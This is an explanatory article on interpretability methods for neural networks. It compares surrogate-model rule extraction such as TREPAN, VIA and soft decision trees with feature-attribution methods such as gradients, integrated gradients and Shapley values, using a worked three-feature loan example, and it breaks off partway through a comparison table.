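# Teaching-based explanations of neural network decisions, and how they differ from attribution

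## Explaining a network by teaching and explaining it by scoring inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from rules written by a programmer. Networks sort photographs, screen loan applications and translate text, and the people who rely on them often want to know why a network gave a particular answer. Teaching-based explanation and attribution are two ways to try to find out. In a teaching-based explanation, a *student*, which may be a simpler model, another network or a person, learns to predict the answers of the trained network, called the *teacher*. An *attribution* scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the network's output.

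### What a network computes

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the standard feed-forward design in detail. Numbers describing a case enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers of simple units, and arrive at an output layer. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and sends the sum through a transfer function. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), which maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the outputs are close to the correct answers for a set of examples.

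For example, a lender's network might receive three yes/no facts about an applicant, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income, no missed payments, and long residence at one address. The network can be a single unit with a weight of 4 on each fact and a bias of −6. An applicant with two yes answers gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88. An applicant with only one gets 4 − 6 = −2, which becomes 0.12.

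These outputs are numbers, and a number is not yet a decision. As Craven points out, every classifying network comes with a decision procedure, usually left implicit: predict yes when the output exceeds 0.5, say, or, with one output unit per class, pick the class whose unit has the highest value. An explanation of a decision therefore concerns the network and this procedure together. With a cut-off of 0.5 the lender's network approves anyone for whom at least two facts hold. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.9, only applicants with all three get through, although no weight has changed. (The cut-off stays at 0.5 from here on.)

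A patient reader can work out the rule from four numbers, but this quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. The networks Craven had in mind contained hundreds or thousands of weights, and large current ones contain billions. One weight is usually not hard to understand, but so many are. Hidden layers add to the difficulty because they let the effect of one feature depend on the values of others, so no single weight gives a feature's effect on the answer. Even the tiny loan network has a version of this problem, since long residence changes the decision only for applicants for whom exactly one of the other two facts is true. The last difficulty Craven describes is that a feature a person would recognise may be spread over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other features.

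In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) accept that a network's full set of weights could count as a complete explanation, and note that a student who received them could reproduce the network perfectly. But they exclude the weights by admitting only explanations in a form that people can understand.

### One network, explained twice

Here is everything the loan network does.

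| Steady income | No missed payments | Long residence | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

A student who cannot see the weights has to learn from the network's answers alone. The student can send the network, which acts as the teacher, *queries*, which are inputs submitted to learn its answers. These inputs are often invented. The lender may never have met an applicant with long residence and nothing else, but the network will still classify such a person. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) counts the ability to query invented inputs as an advantage over learning rules directly from the training data, where missing combinations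 of features stay missing.

Eight queries fill the table. The student might first guess "approve if income is steady", which matches six of the eight rows. This rule fails for the applicant who has only a steady income and the one who has everything except a steady income. A small decision tree that splits on income first, then on the other two facts, gets every row right. The same rule can be stated more briefly as "approve if at least two of the three facts hold". Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use conditions of this "m-of-n" form in the trees that their program TREPAN learns from a network's answers.

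The student's rule is a *surrogate*, a readable model trained to give the same answers as the teacher. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe how a user can reason with the surrogate directly instead of querying the network. A loan officer who knows the rule "at least two of three" can work out any applicant's result without running the network.

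A complete table for thirty yes/no facts has more than a billion rows, so a real student sees only a sample, generalises from it, and may be wrong about the rows it never saw.

The decision column holds the network's answers, which may be wrong about whether an applicant would repay, so a student of the network has to learn its mistakes along with everything else. In an experiment from *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), an image classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". Anyone who has understood that classifier should predict "flagpole" for this photograph, even though it obviously shows a barn.

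An attribution method starts from one row. Take the applicant in the second row, with a steady income, no missed payments and a short residence, whom the network approves. Vidal and Ferry define feature attribution as assigning each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction on one fixed input. One widely used score, the Shapley value, averages how far each fact shifts the expected decision over all the orders in which the facts could become known. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight rows as equally likely, the scores come out as follows:

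- steady income: +1/3
- no missed payments: +1/3
- short residence: −1/6

The scores add up to 1/2, the difference between this applicant's result (1) and the average over the whole table (1/2). They are useful, particularly to the applicant, because they show that income and payment record helped the application equally and that the short residence counted against it.

The same calculation for the applicant in the top row, who has all three facts, gives +1/6 to each. Steady income now has half its previous score, although the network and its rule have not changed. The scores describe one applicant's result and don't show how to work out the result for the next applicant, who has a steady income and a long residence but has missed a payment.

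### Two meanings of "pedagogical"

Researchers have used *pedagogical* in two senses to describe teaching-based explanations, which can confuse readers who move between older and newer papers.

The older meaning comes from work on extracting rules from networks. Early methods searched through candidate rules and tested them against the network one by one. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* recast the task as a learning problem, with the network as the thing to be learned. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), the name "pedagogical" came from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and works only from its inputs and outputs, as the student did when filling in the loan table. *Rule-Extraction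 Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) defines a decompositional method as one that extracts rules at each hidden and output unit and then combines them. Reading the rule off the weights 4, 4, 4 and the bias −6 would have been decompositional.

Nobody in that picture prepares a lesson for the student's benefit. The network classifies whatever input arrives, and the student does the rest.

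The newer meaning is closer to ordinary teaching and draws on cognitive science. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) summarise the underlying idea that a rational teacher picks the examples most likely to make the student infer the correct concept. In one standard task, the teacher knows a rectangle and the student has to guess its boundary from points inside it. Human teachers tend to pick opposite corners, which show where the boundary is far better than two points from the middle would. Milli and colleagues trained one network to teach such concepts to another, which does not explain a classifier's decisions, but other researchers have since applied the idea to that problem. Yang and colleagues choose example images that should lead a person to predict an image classifier's actual answers. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues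 (2022) adjust the highlights on an input according to how well a student network trained with them predicts the teacher network's outputs. They compare this to scaffolding, the support that a teacher adds to help pupils learn.

Chosen examples, highlights and explanatory sentences are all *teaching signals*: things the student receives beyond the teacher's plain answers on ordinary inputs.

The loan table shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the student already assumes that the rule has the form "at least k of the three facts" and only needs to find k. An approved applicant with exactly two facts and a refused applicant with exactly one are enough to show that k = 2. The top and bottom rows of the table are just as true, but they leave k = 1, k = 2 and k = 3 all possible. A student who makes no assumption about the form of the rule needs all eight rows. Whether a lesson is good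 therefore depends on the student, which is why Yang and colleagues build an explicit model of the person receiving the explanation.

An example from Pruthi and colleagues connects the two meanings. A prospective graduate student studies past applicants' profiles and the admissions committee's verdicts, then tries to predict future verdicts. This matches the 1995 set-up, with the committee as the black box. The committee then attaches an explanation to each past verdict. Good explanations should improve the student's predictions about new applicants, and Pruthi and colleagues measure the explanations' value by the size of that improvement. An explanation such as "we received far too many applications" would not improve the predictions.

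The newer work adds a teaching signal to the older arrangement and changes what people receive as the explanation. In rule extraction, the trained student is the explanation because people can read it. The newer work instead offers the lesson as the explanation, with a student network that may be unreadable and that either benefits from the lesson or tests it. The term *pedagogical method* is best kept for its 1995 meaning, since *teaching signal* covers what the later work adds.

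### Where the two families differ

Most surrogates, like attributions, are produced after training. The term *post hoc*, which means "after training", therefore applies to both, though people often use it as if it were another name for attribution. Vidal and Ferry list both feature scores and surrogate models among the explanations that researchers typically generate after training. There are exceptions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe rule-extraction methods that simplify the network, or require a special way of training it, to make the rules easier to extract. The loan student needed only a finished network that would accept queries.

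Teaching produces a model that someone can use or a lesson that someone can learn from, whereas attribution produces a score for each part of the input.

The scope usually differs too. The rule "at least two of three" covers all eight kinds of applicant, while the scores +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6 apply to only one. But some surrogates are local, meaning they imitate the teacher only near a single input. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model around one case. Vidal and Ferry class it as a surrogate, whereas Pruthi and colleagues test it as an attribution method. Both descriptions are fair, because LIME trains a small student and then presents what the student learned as scores.

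The difference that matters most in practice is how each kind of explanation can be tested. A surrogate makes predictions, so anyone can run it on new applicants and count how often it agrees with the network. A score of −1/6 for short residence doesn't predict any particular decision, so testing it requires a further procedure. Pruthi and colleagues provide one by using attributions to train a student model. The student receives the highlighted words during training but not during the test, so any improvement in its results must come from what it learned about the teacher.

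Yang and colleagues' teaching method is mathematically equivalent to an existing attribution method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations, when it is applied to single pixels instead of whole images. In that case, it chooses the pixels most likely to lead a model of the learner to the classifier's answer.

These checks are meant to test three properties. *Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the teacher's on a stated population of inputs. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps a student predict the teacher's outputs on unseen inputs, compared with having no explanation. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what produces the teacher's decision. A surrogate could match the teacher on all eight rows of the loan table and still be wrong about how the teacher reaches its decisions.

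## Simpler models trained on the network's answers

Early rule-extraction programs tested candidate rules against the network one by one, and there were a great many to test. Craven points out that in a rule made of conditions joined by "and", each yes/no fact can appear as a yes or a no, or be absent, so n facts allow 3<sup>n</sup> rules. Three facts allow 27 rules, and thirty allow about 200 trillion.

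Saito and Nakano built one of the first such programs in 1988, for a medical diagnosis network. They capped the number of symptoms per rule and skipped combinations that never occurred in the training data. They still got a huge number of rules for a fairly simple problem, according to *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, a later chapter by Andrews, Tickle and Diederich. The cap also made the program's check unreliable. Suppose a network predicts a disease only when one symptom is present and three others are absent. Craven explains that a program limited to two absences per rule may accept a rule that omits the third and is therefore wrong for some patients.

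Some researchers responded by looking inside the network to narrow the search. Others gave up the search and trained a readable model on the network's answers.

### The 1995 taxonomy

Reviewers still use the classification scheme introduced in Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 survey. It compares methods by the form of their rules, how much they use the network's internal workings (translucency), whether they need a specially trained network, the quality of their rules, and how much computation they need. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, considers translucency the most important of the five criteria. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that later surveys mostly sort methods by translucency alone. Its three classes are decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic.

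In the loan network, where each fact has a weight of 4 and the bias is −6, a decompositional method looks for sets of weights that add up to more than 6. One weight is not enough, but any two are, which gives three rules, one for each pair of facts. Together they mean "at least two of three". The weights also shorten the search. Because all three are positive, a "no" can never help an applicant, so the method can ignore every approval rule that requires one. Craven calculates that this kind of shortcut reduces the number of candidate rules for n facts from 3<sup>n</sup> to 2<sup>n</sup>, or from 200 trillion to about a billion for thirty facts.

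In a network with hidden layers, the method repeats the search for each hidden and output unit, then substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules. This works only if every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off. Logistic units often take values in between, and the rules then describe a simplified version of the network.

Pedagogical methods don't use the network's hidden units, so the teacher doesn't have to be a neural network. Craven and Shavlik note that their program TREPAN could also learn from a classifier that compares each new case with its nearest stored examples.

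Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, but reviewers disagree about how. In Andrews, Tickle and Diederich's chapter, an eclectic method uses knowledge of the weights and architecture to help a learning algorithm. Al Iqbal's program, HERETIC, trains a small decision tree to imitate each unit and then substitutes the trees into one another. Al Iqbal calls HERETIC eclectic because its rules come from learning instead of from an analysis of weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify CRED, which also fits trees to individual units, as decompositional.

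### A method that is hard to classify

Reviewers disagree even more about validity interval analysis (VIA). Thrun designed it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* to prove that a proposed rule holds for every input it covers. The proof works by assuming that the rule fails for some of those inputs and looking for a contradiction.

VIA can prove the rule "approve anyone with a steady income and no missed payments" by contradiction. It fixes those two inputs at 1 and lets the third, long residence, lie anywhere between 0 and 1. These ranges are the validity intervals. It then assumes that the network refuses the applicant, which requires an output of at most 0.5 and so a weighted sum of at most 0. But the sum is already 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 before residence counts, and residence can only raise it. No input fits all the intervals, which proves the rule.

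VIA does not confirm the broader rule "approve anyone with a steady income". Under this rule, the sum can lie anywhere between −2 and 6. Assuming a refusal narrows the intervals for the other two facts, since neither can then exceed 0.5, but some inputs still fit that assumption.

When a network has hidden layers, VIA narrows the intervals one layer at a time, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. It uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under linear constraints. The logistic function isn't linear, but it always rises, so an interval for a unit's output converts directly into an interval for its weighted sum. Because VIA treats the layers separately, its intervals can stay wider than necessary. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) points out that VIA therefore never accepts a false rule but sometimes rejects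 a true one.

All of this requires the weights. Yet Andrews, Tickle and Diederich call VIA "the epitome of a pedagogical approach", because its rules link inputs directly to outputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) also lists it as pedagogical, right after defining pedagogical methods as ones that don't analyse the weights. Al Iqbal classes it as pedagogical too. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class VIA as eclectic, and Corbett-Clark puts it in a separate "functional" class for methods that pass whole sets of values through the network.

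Some reviewers classify VIA by what its finished rules describe, and others by what information the method needs. VIA's rules describe the network as a whole, as a pedagogical method's do. But an outsider who can only submit applications to the lender and read the decisions could not run VIA. If we define a pedagogical method as one that needs only the network's answers, VIA is not pedagogical, and "eclectic" is the best of the three labels.

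A method's class can depend on a single component. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 program starts with a rule describing a single example and drops conditions one by one, checking each time that the network still gives the same answer for every input the rule covers. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich call the program pedagogical if it uses VIA for this check and decompositional if it uses a routine that searches the network's weights.

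### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, grows a decision tree. Each internal node holds a test, each branch is an outcome of that test, and each leaf gives a decision. TREPAN does not search through a list of rules or prove anything about the network.

TREPAN runs every training example through the network and replaces the recorded label with the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

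**Queries.** Suppose the tree has already split on steady income, and TREPAN is working on the branch for applicants without one. Only the network's answers about such applicants are useful there, so TREPAN generates some by fixing steady income at "no" and drawing the other values at random, each as often as it occurs in the training data. Further down the tree, a generated case must satisfy every test on the path from the root. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, the generated cases reflect how common each value is but not which values occur together. If the features included age and length of residence, TREPAN could send the network a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for thirty years.

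TREPAN considers at least a set number of cases, real and invented, before choosing a test to split a node. Craven and Shavlik used 1,000. TREPAN scores each possible test by its gain ratio, which is how much the test reduces uncertainty about the network's answer, divided by the uncertainty in the test's own outcome. On the eight-row loan table, each of the three facts scores 0.19.

TREPAN then extends the best single-feature test into an m-of-n test, which requires at least m of n conditions. It can add a condition and either keep m the same or raise it by one. Starting from "steady income", adding a condition and raising m gives "steady income and no missed payments", which scores 0.38. Adding long residence while still requiring two conditions gives "at least two of three", which scores 1, the maximum, because it completely separates the approvals from the refusals. The finished tree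 has one internal node, whereas a tree that tests one fact at a time needs five.

**Growth.** Ordinary tree programs finish one branch before starting on the next. TREPAN always expands the node where a split could do most for the tree's agreement with the network. It ranks each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree already gives the network's answer. A node with reach 0.40 and fidelity 0.90 scores 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. A node with reach 0.10 and fidelity 0.70 scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. TREPAN expands the first node first, even though the tree is wrong three times as often at the second. The score is the share of all cases that the tree currently gets wrong at that node, here 4 in 100 against 3 in 100. The order matters because the tree may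 run out of permitted nodes before it has dealt with every error.

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for nearly all the cases there. It keeps querying the network until there is less than a 5% chance that the most common answer covers less than 95% of those cases. If every answer is the same, about 59 queries are enough, because if 5% of cases got a different answer, 59 identical answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The user also limits the number of internal nodes, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15.

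### Results on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples); recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples); and identifying US Congress members' party from their votes (435 members). They compared it with two programs that learn trees directly from the data: C4.5, a standard program that tests one feature per node, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests like TREPAN's. They measured fidelity and accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly) on the test cases.

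| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

The network was the most accurate on every task, and TREPAN came second. TREPAN's lead over the other two tree programs was statistically significant on every task except promoters.

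The trees were small as well. These are average sizes, with a "symbol" being one condition in a test, so that "at least two of three" counts as three symbols:

| Task | TREPAN nodes | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN symbols | C4.5 symbols | ID2-of-3 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
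| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees always had fewer nodes than C4.5's, but each node contained more symbols. On the promoters dataset, TREPAN's trees contained twice as many symbols as C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they based this on the counts alone and did not ask anyone to read the trees. Size is still a common stand-in for readability, and Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity as a widely used practical proxy for transparency.

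### Why the network can be a better source than the data

A tree trained on the network's answers can beat one trained on the real outcomes, which may seem odd. Al Iqbal reports the natural objection that anyone who wants a tree should train it on the data and skip the network, which makes mistakes of its own.

One answer is that the network removes contradictions. Two patients with identical test results can have different diagnoses in the records, because of an error or a factor nobody measured. A program that builds decision trees may add branches to accommodate such cases. The network gives identical inputs identical answers, so a simpler model trained on those answers gets examples that Andrews, Tickle and Diederich describe as free of noise and conflicts.

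The network can also label additional examples. A tree learned only from the original data has fewer cases to work with at each successive level. In each round of the heart-disease experiment, about 270 patients were available for training, so after four even splits only about 17 would remain at each node. C4.5 has to choose its next test using those 17. TREPAN can generate enough artificial patients to bring the total to 1,000 and use the network to label them.

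The invented patients are useful only if the network's answers about them are good. In these experiments the networks generalised better than the trees learned from data, so their answers carried information that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 had not extracted from the same records. Craven's thesis likewise limits its claim of superior accuracy to problems where networks outperform conventional tree programs. When a network is less accurate than those programs, a student that imitates it faithfully will be too.

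The comparison with ID2-of-3 helps to rule out the possibility that TREPAN did better because m-of-n tests suit these problems. ID2-of-3 used the same kind of test and scored 74.6% on heart disease, against TREPAN's 81.8%. The two programs also grow trees differently, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the network's answers. But the results across tasks are consistent with those answers helping more when there are fewer examples. TREPAN's lead over the better of the other two programs was 7.2 percentage points on heart disease, which had the fewest examples, and only 0.5 points on protein coding, which had by far the most.

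TREPAN's tree is meant to describe the network, and its accuracy is a side benefit. A tree trained on patient records describes the disease, so it would not describe the network even if it were more accurate.

### What a size limit costs

Craven and Shavlik limited the size of their trees to keep them readable, but acknowledged that only a very large tree can closely match some networks. The size needed depends partly on what a single test in the tree can express.

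Suppose the lender now uses nine yes/no facts and approves anyone with at least five. One m-of-n node represents this rule exactly. A tree that tests one fact at a time needs at least 251 internal nodes, because it needs a separate leaf for each of the 126 ways of having exactly five facts and each of the 126 ways of having exactly four. Any smaller tree gets some applicants wrong. One that looks at only five of the nine facts and follows the majority needs 19 nodes, already over TREPAN's limit, and agrees with the lender on about 79% of the possible applicants. These errors come from the tree's limited size rather than from faulty learning.

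Curved boundaries are harder still. Thrun used VIA on a network that had learned to predict from a robot arm's joint angles where its tip would be and whether it would hit the table. Some rules were very general, such as one that set upper limits on only two of the five joint angles and covered 17.1% of all possible positions. But the first 10 rules covered 30.2%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The remaining positions lay close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where each new rule covered only a tiny region.

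Corbett-Clark describes a similar result from Filer and Austin, whose program also produced rules about ranges of values. On a problem with four continuous features, the program needed about 2,000 rules to come close to the network's accuracy, and cutting them to about 60 reduced accuracy by roughly 20%.

Thrun doubted that a compact and accurate set of rules exists for every network. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote. A short student of a complicated teacher has to leave something out, and a user who sees only the student cannot tell what. (How to measure the disagreement is a separate problem, because the answer depends on which inputs the user tests.)

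### Hard labels and soft targets

Only one of the 14 programs that Hailesilassie compared in 2016 was built for deep networks. Hailesilassie thought that pedagogical methods could be used for these networks, since the number of hidden layers makes no difference when the student model is trained only on the network's answers. By then researchers were also using more of the information in each answer.

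TREPAN learns from *hard labels*, which give only the class the network chose. El Mekkaoui and colleagues contrast these with *soft targets*, the probabilities the network assigned to the classes. The loan network outputs 0.88 for an applicant with two of the three facts and 0.998 for an applicant with all three. Both have the hard label "approve", which doesn't show that the first applicant is much closer to refusal.

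Soft targets can reveal much more than hard labels. If the loan network is known to be a single logistic unit, four exact outputs are enough to recover all its weights: one for an applicant with none of the facts, and one for each applicant with a single fact. Undoing the logistic function turns the first output into the bias, −6, and each of the others into −2, so every fact must add 4. The hard label for all four applicants would be "refuse". If the lender then raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, a student trained on soft targets can predict that applicants with two facts will now be refused, whereas a student trained on the old hard labels has to be retrained on the new decisions.

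Frosst and Hinton used soft targets to train the tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). The tree's branching is also soft, because each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going right, rather than simply sending the case left or right. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so the whole tree can learn by gradually adjusting its weights, as a network does. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree's prediction comes from the leaf the case is most likely to reach.

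On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45%, and one trained with the network's probabilities reached 96.76%. As with TREPAN, which used a different kind of student, training with the network's answers produced a more accurate tree than training on the true labels alone, but the tree was still less accurate than the network.

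The soft tree is harder to read than TREPAN's, though, because a node in it weighs every pixel in the image. A person can display those weights as a picture and see roughly which strokes the node responds to, but cannot restate the test in a few words.

### Choosing what to learn from

TREPAN generates each feature's value separately, so it wastes some queries on unrealistic cases. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) addresses this by modeling the training data as a mixture of overlapping clusters and drawing invented cases from that mixture. Values that tend to occur together in the data then tend to occur together in the queries. For each node, the program draws new cases that satisfy the tests above it, as TREPAN does.

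They also proved that, as the number of queries grows, the tree converges to the one that the same node-by-node procedure would build with unlimited cases from the mixture. This addresses the error that comes from a limited sample. It doesn't guarantee that the tree agrees with the network, because a small tree can't fit a complicated function even with unlimited cases.

Choosing inputs is harder when the network controls something, because its decisions affect which inputs come next. For example, a tree might be trained to copy a network that plays the video game Pong, using recordings of the network's games. If the tree makes a small mistake, the paddle can end up somewhere the network would never have left it. The recordings don't show what to do from that position, so the tree may make another mistake.

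VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), collects training data by letting the student, a decision tree, play. It runs the current tree, records the situations the tree reaches, labels each with the action the network would take, adds these examples to the training set, and trains a new tree. This loop comes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where, by the network's estimates, the worst action would be much worse than the best. In Pong, for example, copying the network's exact move matters much more just before the ball arrives than when it is far away. The weighting lets a tree with few nodes use them where errors do the most harm.

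Bastani and colleagues extracted trees that performed as well as the original networks on three tasks: a version of Atari Pong, a simpler Pong-like game, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trees were simple enough to check automatically, and the team proved that the tree for the simpler game never loses. Such a proof applies to the tree, not the network, so the safe course is to use the tree instead of the network.

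Others have replaced the tree with a short program. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues trained several kinds of small program to imitate expert networks on a range of control tasks. No kind offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task, and some of the more readable programs performed better than less readable ones. The effect of a size limit on performance therefore varies from task to task, so someone who wants a readable controller has reason to try several kinds.

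### Students for networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so a table of features does not suit it. A natural student is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as each symbol arrives. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of a's.

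*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the teacher on every string. If it does not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which they differ, and the algorithm revises the automaton.

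Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible internal states into a limited number of regions and compare the proposed automaton with this simplified version of the network. When the two disagree on a string, the method runs that string through the original network. Either the automaton was wrong and the string becomes the learner's counterexample, or the regions were too coarse and the method divides them further. Because the method uses the network's internal states, it counts as eclectic under the 1995 taxonomy, even though the student learns from queries.

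The counterexamples were also useful for finding mistakes in the network. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on its training or test data. The student's search for counterexamples soon showed that the network also accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. The test set had missed this problem because it was made up of familiar kinds of string.

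### Asking questions of the student

Even when a decision tree is readable, an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision may have to compare dozens of branches. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that makes these comparisons. It translates each path through the tree into a set of linear constraints, and a solver then answers the user's questions about them. The tree can be the decision-maker itself or a surrogate for a neural network or another opaque classifier. The paper builds on earlier work, including TREPAN.

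Users can leave some facts unspecified in their questions. In one example, a tree uses the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. If the room is at −10 °C, a user can ask about every heater setting at once and learn that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Users can also state background knowledge as constraints, such as the fact that an applicant's age cannot decrease, and ask for the smallest change that would produce a different result. For the loan tree, someone with a steady income and a missed payment would learn that long residence is enough for approval.

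State and colleagues regard decision trees as intelligible unless they are large. A solver can search a tree that is too large to read comfortably, so there is less need to keep trees small. A larger tree can agree more closely with the network, but users have to consult it instead of understanding it at a glance. The answers are exact for the tree and hold for the network only where the two agree. State and colleagues explicitly assume high fidelity whenever the tree is a surrogate.

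## Attribution: a score for each part of the input

Attribution methods explain one decision at a time. An applicant refused a loan, for example, may have little interest in how the lender treats everyone else. Most of these methods work directly on the network, without a student.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input x, relative to a baseline input x′, as a list of numbers (a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>), where a<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of feature x<sub>i</sub> to the network's output F(x). The baseline stands for the absence of the features. People usually credit a result to a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline makes this comparison explicit. For photographs, the paper suggests an all-black image. For the loan network, the obvious choice is an applicant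 with a "no" for all three facts.

The definition doesn't settle how to work out the contributions, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods.

### Four formulas

The simplest score is the **gradient**, ∂F/∂x<sub>i</sub>, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The loan network's output is

F(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 6)</sup>).

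For an applicant who has only the first two facts, the gradient is 0.42 for every fact, including the missing one. For an applicant with all three, the gradient is 0.01, because the logistic curve is almost flat there.

This flattening can hide a feature completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is 0, although the input accounts for the whole rise from the baseline.

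**Gradient × input** scores feature i as x<sub>i</sub> × ∂F/∂x<sub>i</sub>. In a linear model, this is the weight times the value, or what the feature adds to the total. A feature with a value of 0 always scores 0, so zero acts as the baseline. Where F is flat, the gradient is still 0, so a feature can score 0 even if it matters to the output.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

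(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα.

Each feature's score is its total change from x′ to x multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

**Shapley values** come from game theory. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest are absent. With n features in a set N, the score of feature i is

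φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The last bracket is the change feature i makes when it joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before i. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the name SHAP for Shapley values that explain a model's output. They show that these are the only additive scores with all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

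More than one method can have good properties, though. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x<sub>1</sub> all the credit, because x<sub>1</sub> is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because whichever number changes second produces the rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

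### What the scores convey about a loan

The table below applies the formulas to two applicants. It also includes the simplest score, which comes from removing one fact and checking whether the decision changes. An absent fact counts as "no". The scores are for steady income, no missed payments and long residence, in that order.

| Score | What it measures | All three facts | First two facts only |
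|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change in the output | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 |
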